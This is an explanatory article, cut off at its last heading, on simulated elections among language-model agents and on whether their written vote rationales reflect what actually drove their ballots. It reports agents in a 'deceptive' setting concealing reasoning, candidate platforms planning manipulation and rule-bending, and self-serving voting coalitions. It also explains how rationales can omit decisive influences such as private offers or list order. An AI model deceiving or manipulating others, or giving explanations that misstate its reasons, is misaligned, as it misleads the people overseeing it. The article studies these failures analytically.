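# Elections among AI agents: how language models explain their votes and whether the explanations match

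## What is an election among AI agents?

An election among AI agents is a vote in which language models are the voters and often the candidates too. An agent here is a language model that acts over several steps, with instructions, a memory and a set of permitted actions, including voting. Researchers hold these elections to see how groups of models govern themselves, or to imitate a human electorate. Developers use them to choose an answer when several agents have discussed a problem and still disagree. Many of these voters also write down why they voted as they did, but their explanations may not match their votes.

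### The election cycle

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fishing village that elects a leader every month. The villagers share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish, and they earn $1,000 for each ton they catch. The simulation ends if the stock falls too low. The program, AgentElect, repeats the same steps each month.

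Each candidate is first prompted to write a platform, the policies it offers the voters, in three parts: principles for sustainable fishing, a way of allotting quotas, and an approach to enforcement. Every voter then receives all the platforms in random order, to guard against a tendency to pick whichever candidate is listed first.

Each voter returns a candidate's name, which is its ballot, and the reasoning behind that choice, called the vote rationale. The program counts only the ballots, so a vote goes to the named candidate even if the rationale favors another. The candidate with the most ballots wins, and a random draw settles ties.

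The winner's agenda then goes into the prompts of all the agents, including those who voted against it, and each agent decides in private how much to catch. The agenda only guides that decision, so an agent can still take more than the winner's quota. Afterwards the leader reports on the harvest, the villagers discuss it, and each agent reflects on what to do next. The program stores these events, along with past votes, in the agents' memories. One villager's memory contains the entry "I voted for Julia." Such entries can appear in later prompts, so a voter may see its own earlier votes when it writes its next rationale.

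Other simulations give the winner firmer powers. In *LLM Economist* (2025), workers elect a planner every tax year by majority rule. Each candidate publishes a tax schedule before the vote, and the winner's schedule applies to everyone. The workers have therefore lived under that schedule by the time they vote again.

### Three designs

Experiments differ in where the candidates come from and in whom the voters are supposed to be.

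In the most literal kind of AI election, agents elect one of themselves. In *LLM Economist*, the tax planners come from among the workers. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes a leader-election game in which agents vote in repeated rounds and lobby one another between votes. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!* describes how agents in the AI Village chose a leader by vote and runoff. The voters have a stake in the result because they go on working under the winner. Candidates can campaign, bargain and, where the rules allow, vote for themselves. In AgentElect, the candidates are villagers, but only the other villagers vote.

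Researchers who want more control write the platforms themselves. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) places seven invented parties at set positions on a single scale from progressive to conservative and has groups of 100 agents vote on them. The researchers know exactly how the platforms differ, which is hard to arrange when the candidates improvise. *CollabSim* (2026) has a related set-up that resembles a hiring panel. The agents receive a list of candidates for a role, and each agent holds a document with information about them. The panel then discusses the candidates and votes. These candidates are only descriptions, so they cannot answer questions or make promises.

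In the third design, agents play human voters. Each agent receives a persona, a description of a character with details such as age, income and opinions. *FlockVote* (2025) gives its agents demographic profiles and summaries of the 2024 US presidential candidates' positions on the economy, immigration and abortion, then asks how the person in the profile would vote. Onami and colleagues also run elections modelled on seven real countries. Their voters have a locality, a religion and a party they usually vote for. The researchers replace the parties' names with anonymous labels, so that the model has to base its vote on the platform and the voter's circumstances instead of a familiar name.

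In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), a small change to the prompt determines whether a model votes as a persona or as itself. One prompt gives the model a written profile of a person voting on a policy proposal and asks for that person's vote. Another omits the profile and asks whether the model would support the proposal, based on its own opinion of whether such a policy would benefit society. The model answers both with a reason and a Yes or No, but "I" refers to the persona in the first answer and to the model in the second. If a persona voter writes that it backs a candidate because its rent has gone up, the rent is a detail of the character's life, so the sentence isn't evidence of the model's own priorities.

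Some studies combine these designs. In PoliticalSim, voters choose among invented parties but also have personas, with incomes and a history of taxes paid and benefits received. Their votes therefore depend on both the party platforms and the personal circumstances that the researchers wrote.

### What a voter produces

An AI voter can produce a ballot, a vote rationale, a reasoning trace and public speech, but few experiments collect all four.

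The ballot is whatever the election counts. It is a name in AgentElect and a Yes or No in *From Delegates to Trustees*. In FlockVote, each agent gives a probability for each candidate and one for voting for someone else or not voting, and FlockVote adds these up across the electorate.

The vote rationale is the explanation a voter writes for its ballot, before or after choosing. The voter usually gives it in the same response as the ballot because the prompt asks for both. *From Delegates to Trustees*, for example, requests a data record with one field for the reason and one for the vote.

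A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its answer, and the other agents often cannot see it. In a sample from the ninth round of the leader-election game, one agent's trace is 17,642 characters long, while its answer is a few lines. Public speech is what an agent says to the others, such as campaign messages and debate contributions.

That sample shows how much these texts can differ even when one model writes them minutes apart. In the trace, the agent works out who is siding with whom and notes that another agent kept its vote despite an attempt to persuade it in the previous round. The ballot is a single line naming agent 2. In the message, the agent speaks of a "critical impasse", tells agent 6 that joining the coalition would bring a "swift and fair resolution", and asks agent 9 to stop splitting the vote. The answer contains no separate rationale. The message gives reasons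 for agents 6 and 9 to change their votes, which a reader could easily mistake for the agent's own reasons for its vote.

The rules of the experiment affect what each text can contain. In CollabSim, speaking and voting are separate actions. Agents may vote only at the opening and the close, and their instructions forbid them to reveal their voting intentions during the discussion. An agent that argues without hinting at its choice is following these instructions, so its silence is poor evidence that it wants to hide anything. In *LLM Economist*, by contrast, each candidate publishes its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that led to its tax schedule, for the voters to read. Reasoning written for voters is closer to a campaign document than to a private trace. Interpreting any of these texts requires knowing who could read it and whether the writer knew that.

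### Voting rules

The rule of the election decides what a ballot looks like. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* sets out the common ones:

- Under plurality rule, each voter picks one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins.
- Under approval voting, each voter names every candidate it finds acceptable and the candidate with the most approvals wins.
- Under ranked voting, each voter puts the candidates in order and a formula turns the orders into a winner.

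One such formula is the Borda count. With four candidates, it gives a candidate three points for each first-place ranking, two for each second, one for each third and none for each last.

The voting rule can change the winner even when the voters' rankings stay the same. The encyclopedia's example has 21 voters and candidates A, B, C and D. Three voters rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. Plurality elects A, who has eight first places against seven for B and six for C, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last. The Borda count elects B with 44 points, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20.

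AI agents use all of these rules. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), agents choose among their own proposed answers by single votes, rankings or approval lists. They also use cumulative voting, in which each agent spreads up to 25 points over the answers.

Readers can check more of a voter's rationale when the ballot records more of its preferences. Suppose a voter writes that Julia is best and Kate is a close second. A plurality ballot for Julia can confirm that she was the voter's first choice, but it doesn't show where Kate placed. A ranked ballot could contradict either claim. If the voter approves both candidates on an approval ballot, the ballot doesn't show which one it preferred.

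Voters may also have tactical reasons. A sincere voter picks the ballot that best reflects its opinion of the candidates, whereas a strategic voter picks the one it expects to lead to the best result, given how others are likely to vote. Onami and colleagues allow for this in their simulation by holding each vote twice. The agents first vote without knowing what the others chose, and give a ranking and an explanation. Then they see the totals, receive a reminder of their earlier choice, and vote again. Except under proportional representation, where parties win seats roughly in line with their votes, the second prompt includes a discussion of wasted votes, permission to vote strategically and the names of the likely winners. An agent could then write that it prefers one party and vote for another without contradicting itself, provided its explanation mentions the tactic. Otherwise, the explanation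 and the vote would appear to conflict.

### Stated and revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says she would choose when asked in general terms, while a revealed preference is what her actual choices imply. Someone who tells a survey that she prefers cooking at home but orders takeaway four nights a week has a stated preference for cooking and a revealed preference for takeaway.

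The distinction comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to the chooser's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the proposal was highly influential, but most economists have not gone that far and still treat preferences as mental. Both kinds of evidence are still used. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions describes them as two ways of valuing things that have no market price. A stated-preference study uses a questionnaire to ask what people would pay for an outcome, or accept in exchange for it, while a revealed-preference study relies on observation.

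In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) apply the distinction between stated and revealed preferences to language models. They define a stated preference as the principle a model endorses in reply to a general question, and a revealed preference as the principle implied by its choice in a concrete situation. One of their general questions asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations. In the matching situations, a nurse or an engineer walks into a room and speaks, and the model must fill in "she" or "he".

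In an election, the general question might be whether a community should share its income equally or reward those who work most, and the concrete choice would be a ballot between two platforms that differ on that question. A vote rationale is a statement about one particular choice, so it is neither an answer to the general question nor the choice itself. A voter can explain a ballot accurately even when the ballot contradicts a value the model professed earlier. The ballot shows which candidate the voter wanted only if the voter chose sincerely, and it shows the model's own preference only if the model was not playing someone else.

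### Why the match matters

Rationales are much easier to read than a model's internal computations. Developers read them to audit groups of agents, which Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* argues face pressures that a single agent does not. People affected by a collective decision may want to know why the group made it, and the voters' stated reasons are the most obvious explanation to offer them. Social scientists who use persona voters as stand-ins for an electorate read the rationales hoping to learn why real people in those circumstances vote as they do.

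## How does a language model produce a vote and a rationale?

A language model writes both its vote and its rationale one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The program running the model picks one and adds it to the end, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The model can't change an earlier token, though it can write a correction later. The candidate's name on a ballot is generated the same way, so its probability depends on the prompt and anything the model has already written in its reply.

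### Reasons first or vote first

Let x be the prompt, r the rationale and v the vote. If the model writes its reasons first, the probability of a particular rationale and vote is

P(r|x) P(v|x,r)

The first factor is the probability of the rationale given the prompt. The second is the probability of the vote given the prompt and the rationale. If the model votes first, the probability is

P(v|x) P(r|x,v)

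Probability theory allows both ways of splitting up the same quantity, but in practice they differ in what the model has already written when it makes each choice. A model that votes first names its candidate before writing any of the rationale, so the written rationale can't have affected the vote. It then writes the rationale with the vote already in the text.

This makes agreement between the two almost automatic. The expected share of rationales that support the ballot is a sum over the candidates:

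Σ P(v|x) P(r supports v | x,v)

Suppose the model defends the candidate it has named 99% of the time, whichever candidate that is. This is plausible because the prompt asks for a defense and people who explain a choice in writing nearly always defend it. The sum is then 0.99 whatever the values of P(v|x), since those add up to 1. Now imagine a voter that picks the first candidate on the list 80% of the time. It usually votes for Julia when she is listed first, explaining that her quotas are fairer, and usually votes for Kate and praises her plan when Kate is listed first. List position determines most of this voter's choices, yet 99% of its rationales support the candidate it voted for.

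A rationale written after the vote cannot have caused the vote, but it can still accurately describe what did. The model does a lot of computation before it produces a name, and none of it appears as text. During this computation, Julia's quota plan may have made the model more likely to name her, and the rationale may then mention the plan.

When a model writes its reasons before its vote, the reasons can affect the vote, but they don't always. The prompt may favor Julia so strongly that the model would vote for her after almost any rationale. The model may also choose a candidate before it reaches the "vote" field. If its rationale opens with "I support Julia because", it writes the reasons after making the choice, just as it would if the vote came first.

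### Output formats

The researcher's output format largely decides which formula applies. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, present the Hierarchical Game, in which five agents pay into a common pool and can elect a manager with the power to punish and reward them. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, runs Korean elections with personas built from census records. Their formats, and those of two simulations from the previous section, compare as follows:

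| Simulation | Fields, in order | Reasons come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical Game | thinking, public message, private message, contribution, vote, campaign speech | before the vote |
| Korean elections | reasoning, vote, confidence | before the vote |
| PoliticalSim, invented parties | vote, ranking of all seven parties, ideal tax rate, reason | after the vote |
| PoliticalSim, real countries | vote, reason | after the vote |
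| AgentElect | vote and rationale, order uncertain | probably before the vote |

In the Hierarchical Game, before the agent names a candidate, it fills in a "thinking" field and writes a message to everyone, a message to one other agent and the amount it will pay in. Any of these can affect the vote. The agent has only one "thinking" field for all of its decisions, including the vote, so a reader must work out which sentences concern the election.

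The order of the voter's answers in PoliticalSim affects its ranking as well as its reasons. The voter names one party before ranking all seven, so that party is an obvious choice for first place. A match between its vote and its top-ranked party is therefore weaker evidence of a settled preference than if the ranking had come first.

A field labeled as reasoning may still be filled in after the decision. In a later stage of PoliticalSim, a government bureau negotiates its budget with a committee of legislators. Onami and colleagues ask the bureau's director for "your private reasoning", but only after the director has given its offer and its message to the committee. Legislators voting on a bill also give their vote before their reason. They then report whether the vote differs from their position at the start of the debate. A program can check that report exactly, because the opening position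 and the vote are both recorded.

It is harder to tell whether agents in AgentElect produce the vote or the rationale first. The sample ballots that Faulkner and colleagues publish show each vote above its rationale, but the rationales read as if the agents were still deciding. The agent called Liam begins "Let's analyze each candidate's agenda step-by-step", goes through all four platforms and settles on Julia only in the last paragraph. Another agent, Luke, writes that he "would vote for" whoever balances sustainability and fairness, which would be odd wording if he had already voted.

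AgentElect's parent program also suggests that the model wrote its reasons before its vote. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced the fishing simulation that AgentElect builds on, and its prompt for deciding the catch tells the agent to think step by step and put its final answer after the word "Answer:". If the voting prompt follows that pattern, the samples print the vote and the reasons in reverse order. That seems more likely, although a model can also write something that looks like deliberation after it has voted. The code is public, so anyone who wants to use these rationales as evidence can check.

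### What enters the prompt

A language model's vote can be influenced only by what it learned in training and the text it receives. The model can also use much of that text in its rationale.

The instructions often include a criterion for choosing. PoliticalSim tells voters in its invented elections to pick the candidate "whose policies are most favorable to your own economic circumstances" and profile. A voter that cites its finances to explain its vote may simply be following that instruction. Every AgentElect prompt sets the goal of optimizing income over many months, and the Hierarchical Game tells workers to maximize their own earnings.

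An agent's reasons can also come from its persona. Kang's prompt describes moderate voters as having voted for both camps and as judging candidates on personal quality, economic record and scandals. Kang wrote this description because nearly all moderates had voted for progressive candidates under an earlier prompt. A moderate agent that cites a candidate's economic record may be repeating its persona.

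The candidates write another part of the voter's prompt. In AgentElect, each candidate has a private setting for how much it cares about its own income and how much about the group's, and its instructions forbid it to reveal this. Some candidates reveal it anyway. One self-interested candidate's sample platform supports strict monitoring and adds that the candidate will look for ways to bend the rules in its own favor. In the sample election, a voter called Noah objects to the candidate Jack in almost the same words.

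AgentElect gives each agent a prompt containing ten memories the agent wrote earlier, chosen by how recent they are and by the phase of the simulation. One voter's list has three entries, worded slightly differently, about the group's shared commitment to sustainability. If that voter cites sustainability in its next rationale, it may be evaluating the platforms or repeating its memories.

The Hierarchical Game gives each agent the full history of play, including the private messages addressed to it. A candidate's secret offer can therefore appear in one voter's prompt and nobody else's. An observer who has only the public record can't reconstruct what that voter read.

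Onami and colleagues tested how much the poll information matters by changing parts of the prompt for the second vote. They compared eight versions, all starting from the same first-round ballots. Some versions left out the poll, the list of likely winners or the reminder of the voter's first choice, and one replaced the vote counts with a ranking. Another shuffled the counts among the candidates, so that an unpopular one could appear to be leading. For the model Gemma-4-12B-it, the shuffled poll spread the votes out more than any other change. Such comparisons can reveal an influence on the vote even if no voter mentions it.

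AgentElect also varies an instruction about honesty. In the truthful setting, agents must be honest and give the others a step-by-step rationale. In the deceptive setting, they may "conceal some of" their reasoning and manipulate what they present in public. Faulkner and colleagues include one of these instructions whenever an agent writes a platform, a report or a vote. If a voter in the deceptive setting gives an incomplete rationale, it may therefore be following its instructions. The truthful instruction makes candid wording more likely, but it gives the model no extra information about what influenced its vote.

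### Temperature, list order and forced choice

Even a fixed prompt can lead to different votes, because the program may pick tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model gives each possible token i a score z, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all the tokens. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest scores. At zero, the program always takes the top one.

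Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model would name Julia with probability 0.6 and Kate with probability 0.4, and that 1,000 agents vote on identical prompts. Julia would get about 600 votes at that temperature, about 641 at 0.7 (the setting in the Hierarchical Game), about 692 at 0.5 (which Kang uses) and all 1,000 at zero (the AgentElect setting). A landslide among identical agents may therefore reflect a slight preference that the sampling rule has magnified. If the model writes its reasons before its vote, temperature also affects every word of the rationale, and one early chance word can turn the argument towards another candidate.

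Kang's format includes a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model writes this score as text after the vote, so it may differ from the probability the model gave to the candidate's name. The score therefore may not show whether the model's preference was slight or strong.

Voters in AgentElect disagree even at zero temperature, largely because their prompts differ. They have different names and memories, and they receive the candidates' platforms in different orders. In the sample election, Luke, Olivia and Liam vote for Julia, while Noah votes for Kate. Noah's rationale discusses the candidates in the order Emma, Kate, Julia, Jack, and Liam's in the order Jack, Emma, Julia, Kate. If these orders match their prompts, Noah and Liam each voted for whichever of the two strongest candidates, Julia and Kate, they read about first. Two ballots can't show that the order decided the votes, but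 if it did, readers couldn't tell from the rationales. Luke and Noah both cite transparency, Luke to explain his vote for Julia and Noah to explain his vote for Kate.

Randomizing the list order evens out the effect of position across the electorate, but position can still affect individual votes. PoliticalSim draws a new order for each voter in each round. When a voter switches parties between rounds after seeing the poll, the new order may have contributed to the switch, so the voter's explanation that the poll changed its mind needs other evidence.

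Most of these formats also give voters no way to express indifference. PoliticalSim's legislators may abstain, but its voters must answer with a letter from A to G in the invented elections and choose exactly one party in the real countries. An agent with no real preference still returns a ballot and a reason. The real-country prompt also asks why the voter rejects the other parties, each of which has only two policies on its platform. The model will produce objections on request, even if the alternatives barely affected its choice.

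### Invalid ballots

The program that counts the votes needs them in a form it can process, so Kang's simulation uses a mode that steers the model towards a structured record. The record can still break off at the 300-token limit or name someone who isn't a candidate. The program first tries fuzzy matching, which looks for the listed candidate whose name is closest to what the model wrote. If failures persist, it records an abstention.

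A candidate's vote share is then its number of votes divided by the number of agents that did not abstain. In the run for the 2022 presidential election, 0.6% of the 5,000 agents abstained, or about 30. In the run for the 2020 general election, 7.0% abstained, or about 350. The two main parties finished 0.9 percentage points apart in the 2020 run, a gap of roughly 42 votes, so the agents that abstained could easily have reversed the parties' order if they had voted.

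Kang suggests that agents found it harder to engage with the general elections, where they chose between party labels instead of named people. This is difficult to confirm because an agent that wrote that it would stay at home and an agent that never finished its record would both count as abstaining.

Fuzzy matching can itself create a mismatch between a vote and its rationale. The 2025 simulation left out Lee Jun-seok, who won 8.3% of the real vote. If an agent named him anyway, the program would either assign the ballot to a listed candidate with a similar name or eventually record an abstention, depending on how close a match it required. In the first case, a rationale for Lee Jun-seok would be paired with a vote for someone else. Readers could blame the model for an inconsistency that the program introduced, unless the researchers had kept the original reply.

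When the reasons come first, an agent could reach the length limit before it votes. This is a risk in the Hierarchical Game, which allows 800 tokens for each reply, including the "thinking". AgentElect allows at least 16,000 tokens, which is plenty for both the reasons and the vote.

### Hidden traces and short rationales

Many current models produce a reasoning trace first, whatever format the answer takes. With t for the trace, the probability of the full output for a vote-first format becomes

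P(t|x) P(v|x,t) P(r|x,t,v)

Some models write a reasoning trace before the ballot and a rationale after it. This may apply to part of PoliticalSim, since Onami and colleagues include models such as gpt-oss-20b that can generate a trace. When a model generates one, the short reason in the record is separate from the trace. The model can draw on the trace to write that reason, but its vote is also in the context by then.

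AgentElect's models also differ in whether they have a separate reasoning stage. Faulkner and colleagues describe GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as using thinking tokens and GPT-4.1 as a model without them. This is correct for Gemini, but GPT-4o has no separate reasoning stage. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the rationale is probably the only deliberation they put into words.

The "thinking" field in the Hierarchical Game resembles a trace, but the researchers request it and can read all of it. The field counts towards the reply's 800 tokens, and the other agents receive only the messages. A model's built-in trace comes from its training, and the company that runs the model may return a summary of it or nothing.

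Observers usually see only the short rationale. Kang asks for two or three sentences, a tiny fraction of the length of the leader-election trace described earlier. A rationale that short has to omit most of the deliberation, and what it omits may matter more than what it includes. For example, a voter might weigh Julia's quota plan against a private offer from Kate in its trace, decide to take the offer, and then write a rationale praising Kate's plan for monitoring the catch. The rationale could describe her platform accurately and support the ballot, but only someone with access to the trace or the private message would know about the offer.

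## Which platforms do AI voters choose, and what reasons do they give?

AI voters mostly choose candidates who promise to look after the group, though they also tend to back whichever party leads a poll. This evidence comes from elections held among language models in AgentElect, PoliticalSim and *LLM Economist*. In their published explanations, AgentElect's voters cite sustainability and fairness, while PoliticalSim's voters mostly cite economic matters. *LLM Economist* reports votes but no explanations from the voters.

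### Group-minded candidates

The private setting that tells each AgentElect candidate how much to care about others is an angle θ, which Faulkner and colleagues take from a psychological measure called social value orientation:

tan θ = weight on others' average reward / weight on own reward

At 0 degrees a person cares only about her own reward, at 45 degrees she weighs both equally, and at 90 degrees she cares only about other people's. A negative angle means that she wants the others to do badly. The program draws each candidate's angle from one of four ranges and writes it into the candidate's prompt:

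| Type | Angle in degrees |
| --- | --- |
| Altruistic | 57.15 to 90 |
| Prosocial | 22.45 to 57.15 |
| Individualistic | −12.04 to 22.45 |
| Competitive | −45 to −12.04 |

A balanced election has one candidate of each type. Another line-up replaces the competitive candidate with a second prosocial one, and another replaces the altruist with a second individualist. The voters have no assigned orientation. In a village of eight agents, four are candidates and only the other four vote.

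Faulkner and colleagues ran 640 simulations of up to six months each, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of these, 240 had elections, and the rest had either no leader or a permanent leader of one type. Faulkner and colleagues report that in balanced elections, prosocial and altruistic candidates received 3.0 to 4.0 votes a month, which must be their combined total, since there are only four voters. Competitive candidates often got no votes.

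The models differed in which group-minded candidate they preferred. GPT-4o's voters leaned towards altruists in balanced elections, while GPT-4.1's favored prosocial candidates, though altruists gained ground in later months. Gemini's voters were more willing to back individualists, particularly when the agents were allowed to deceive. In villages of 20, which ran only on GPT-4.1, prosocial candidates had strong support in every setting.

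A statistical test rejected an even spread of votes across the four types (p < 0.0001). The test assumes that votes are independent, but the voters in a village run on the same model, read the same platforms and remember their own past votes. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence, although the preference is clear.

The four rationales in the published sample election give similar reasons. All four voters reject Jack, the individualist, and Emma, the competitive candidate, for putting personal gain first. All four also praise both Julia, the altruist, and Kate, the prosocial candidate, for sustainability and fairness. Three choose Julia because her plan has more detail. Olivia, for example, likes her "more detailed and structured approach to quota calculation". This reason fits the sample platforms that Faulkner and colleagues print, in which Julia explains how she would calculate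 the total catch before dividing it, while Kate promises equal quotas and adjustments without giving a calculation. The rationales closely match the wording of these platforms, which suggests that they are the ones the voters read.

Noah's reason for choosing Kate is weaker. He writes that she "emphasizes transparency and communication", but in his notes on the candidates a few lines earlier, he lists transparency only under Julia. Both platforms promise it, so it can't explain why he preferred Kate.

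Voters needed little insight to reject Jack and Emma, because the self-interested candidates stated their intentions in their platforms. One individualist's platform has the headings "Manipulation" and "Divide and Conquer". A competitive candidate that was allowed to deceive still wrote that it would back quotas that "appear fair but ultimately allow me to maximize my own catch".

### Voter rationality

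Elected leaders seem to have helped the villages. Faulkner and colleagues report that groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders. Their published averages suggest smaller gains. They compare the two kinds of group in eight settings, with the same numbers of runs in each, and a plain average over those settings gives about 43% more fish and 58% longer survival. The paper doesn't explain why the reported gains are larger than these averages, but groups with elected leaders caught more fish in all eight settings.

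Villages with elected leaders also had a reported 16.7% higher total catch than villages with permanent ones. That comparison pools four types of permanent leader, including competitive ones, who usually led their villages to empty the lake in the first month. Permanent prosocial leaders did better than the elected average in seven of the eight settings. Elections therefore helped mainly by keeping villages from being stuck with a selfish leader.

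AgentElect has no setting in which the same four candidates run but the program draws the winner at random. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the voters' choices from the effect of having platforms and a leader.

Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the voters showed high "Voter Rationality", because vote shares correlate strongly with the survival of the lake (r ≈ 0.85). A rational voter in this game would choose the leader under whom it expects to earn the most over many months. But a model that prefers cooperative language could cast the same votes without working out what any platform would do to the lake.

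Some of the results fit that simpler explanation better. GPT-4o's voters favored altruists in balanced elections, especially when the agents had instructions to be honest. Under the same instructions, GPT-4o villages with a permanent altruist leader caught 182 tons on average, while those with a permanent prosocial leader caught 221. Each villager other than the leader caught roughly 24 tons under an altruist and 27 under a prosocial leader, so a voter maximizing its income should have leaned towards the prosocial candidate. With only ten runs for each type of leader, the difference in catch may be partly due to chance.

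Gemini's voters are harder to call rational. They were most willing to elect individualists when deception was allowed, but villages under permanent individualist leaders did badly in that setting. They caught an average of 133 tons, compared with 211 under prosocial leaders. Gemini's villages with elections still survived there for an average of 5.8 of the six months. In the honest setting, Gemini villages with no leader survived for 5.9 months, though they caught much less fish, so a village can evidently survive for reasons that have little to do with voting.

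A better test would give the selfish candidate the altruist's language but keep its quotas the same. A voter that reasons about the lake should still reject that candidate, but one that responds to wording might not.

Voters who choose a cooperative leader don't always stick to her policy. In a sample discussion led by Julia, she proposes a quota of 4.1 tons each. Jack, who caught 20 tons the month before, asks for 6. Three voters, Luke, Noah and Olivia, call his figure a "reasonable compromise", and Julia eventually raises the quota to 5.5. Losing candidates also kept a say in what the village did. Faulkner and colleagues counted how often agents named one another in discussions and found no significant difference between prosocial and competitive candidates.

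### Following the poll

The researchers supplied the platforms in PoliticalSim's invented elections, so no candidate reveals selfish plans in its platform. Onami and colleagues ran ten elections for each of four models. In each election, 100 voters chose among seven parties, once before seeing a poll and once after.

To measure how concentrated the votes were, Onami and colleagues used the effective number of candidates:

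ENC = 1 / Σ f(j)²

Here f(j) is candidate j's share of the vote. The effective number is 7 if seven candidates tie and 1 if one candidate takes every vote. Shares of 50%, 30% and 20% give 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04), or about 2.6.

Political scientists predict that when a district elects M winners and each voter has one vote, voters will abandon hopeless candidates until at most M+1 serious ones remain. This is called the M+1 rule. The table shows the effective number of candidates before and after the poll.

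| Model | 1 seat | 2 seats | 3 seats | 4 seats | Proportional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M+1 rule | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89 → 2.45 | 2.91 → 1.99 | 2.71 → 2.30 | 2.85 → 2.41 | 2.99 → 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.61 → 1.48 | 4.61 → 2.49 | 4.74 → 1.96 | 3.93 → 1.70 | 4.84 → 2.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.22 → 2.27 | 4.22 → 1.89 | 4.66 → 2.89 | 3.90 → 3.30 | 4.40 → 2.20 |
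| Gemma-4-12B-it | 2.59 → 1.80 | 2.86 → 1.94 | 2.90 → 2.74 | 2.50 → 2.68 | 2.95 → 2.15 |

With one seat, the results after the poll fall on either side of the predicted 2, which Onami and colleagues count as support for the rule. But Llama's 1.48 is well below 2, and is about what a race would produce if one party took 80% of the vote. The number should also rise as seats are added, because more parties have a chance of winning. It rises fairly steadily only for Gemma, whose four-seat result is still far below the predicted 5.

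The results under proportional representation are the clearest sign that voters were not acting only on strategy. Voters read in the prompt that "few votes are wasted" under this system, so they had little reason to abandon a small party, and the effective number should hardly have changed. Yet it fell in all four models. The fall was almost exactly as large as with one seat for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma, and larger for Qwen. These voters seem to have followed the crowd whether or not the electoral system rewarded it.

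Onami and colleagues also used the voters' rankings to identify strategic switches. They counted a switch as strategic if the voter's favorite party was trailing and the voter moved to the party it liked best among those with a chance of winning. By this measure, nearly all of the Qwen and Gemma voters who switched in one-seat elections did so strategically. But in those elections, the prompt names only the leading party as a likely winner. If the analysis uses the same cutoff, as its description suggests, moving to the front-runner always counts as strategic, so the measure can't separate tactical voters from those that copy the majority. In elections with more seats, where moving to the front-runner doesn't always count as strategic, only about half of Qwen's switches were strategic.

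The prompt experiment from the previous section helps separate these explanations. One of its eight conditions, a neutral version, kept the vote counts but dropped the advice about strategic voting and the list of likely winners. Another repeated the poll until the fifth round.

Removing the poll had a large effect on Llama's votes, raising the effective number to about 4, close to its first-round level. The neutral version made little difference. Llama's voters were therefore responding mainly to how the other agents had voted, and hardly at all to the advice. Gemma's votes spread out most when the poll was shuffled. If all of Gemma's voters had followed the shuffled poll, their votes would have concentrated on the new front-runner. The wider spread suggests that some followed the false poll and others kept to their earlier choice.

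### Economic reasons

Onami and colleagues sorted the voters' explanations by topic. On average across the models, 56% of explanations mention redistribution, 49% the voter's own finances and 36% the wider economy. The share that mention at least one of the three ranges from 77% for Qwen to 96% for Gemma. The researchers consider this consistent with the theory that economic circumstances influence how people vote.

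The prompts make such explanations very likely. Each voter is given details of its own finances, and in the invented elections it is told to vote based on them. The real-country prompt asks for the party closest to the voter's "interests and views", but includes the same financial details. The 23% of Qwen's explanations that mention none of the three topics are therefore arguably more surprising than the rest.

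The voters often wrote in general terms about basic income (24% of explanations), the cost of living (23%) or low wages (19%), and weren't simply copying figures from the prompt. Only 4% of the explanations mention the balance the voter had built up in the simulation.

The reasons emphasized depended heavily on the model. The tax burden comes up in 34% of gpt-oss-20b's explanations and 4% of Llama's, while the wider economy comes up in 60% of Gemma's and 17% of gpt-oss-20b's. In the real-country elections, reported alongside this count, all four models played voters with the same economic histories. A researcher's conclusion about how much these voters cared about tax could therefore depend on whether they used gpt-oss-20b or Llama.

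In all four models, richer voters in the invented elections tended to choose more conservative parties. This pattern is better evidence that income mattered than the voters' explanations, because it doesn't depend on what they wrote. However, the instruction to vote by economic circumstances could also have produced it. Even with economic details, the simulations of real countries identified the party that won the most seats in only 4 of 28 cases, across four models and seven countries.

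### A self-serving majority

The candidates in *LLM Economist* are workers who would live under their own tax schedules, so voters can gain directly by choosing a candidate whose interests match theirs. In the reasoning published with one sample platform, the candidate expects that lower rates in the middle brackets will win over founders and that teachers won't oppose a small rise at the very top. It adds that the plan keeps its own "reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter".

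*LLM Economist* describes a "tyranny of the masses" in one run with three workers, where two kept electing each other. Two votes were enough to win, so the third worker could never change the result. The two each had a utility (the simulation's measure of well-being) of about 8,000, while the third worker's was about 25% lower.

This looks like a coalition, though perhaps not a deliberate one. Each of the two agents may have compared the tax schedules and found that the other's suited it. They may also have had similar personas, or kept voting for a name that had won before. All of the main experiments in *LLM Economist* use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the strongest tendency to vote for the front-runner in PoliticalSim. Without vote rationales, there is no stated reason to check, and a single run can't show how often such pairs form.

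In a run with 100 workers, by contrast, the leader changed almost every tax year, and each new leader reset the tax schedule. Social welfare jumped when a good schedule won and drifted when a poor one did. A majority is harder to sustain among 100 voters than among three, so the small election is weak evidence of how a larger one would behave.

### Counting themes

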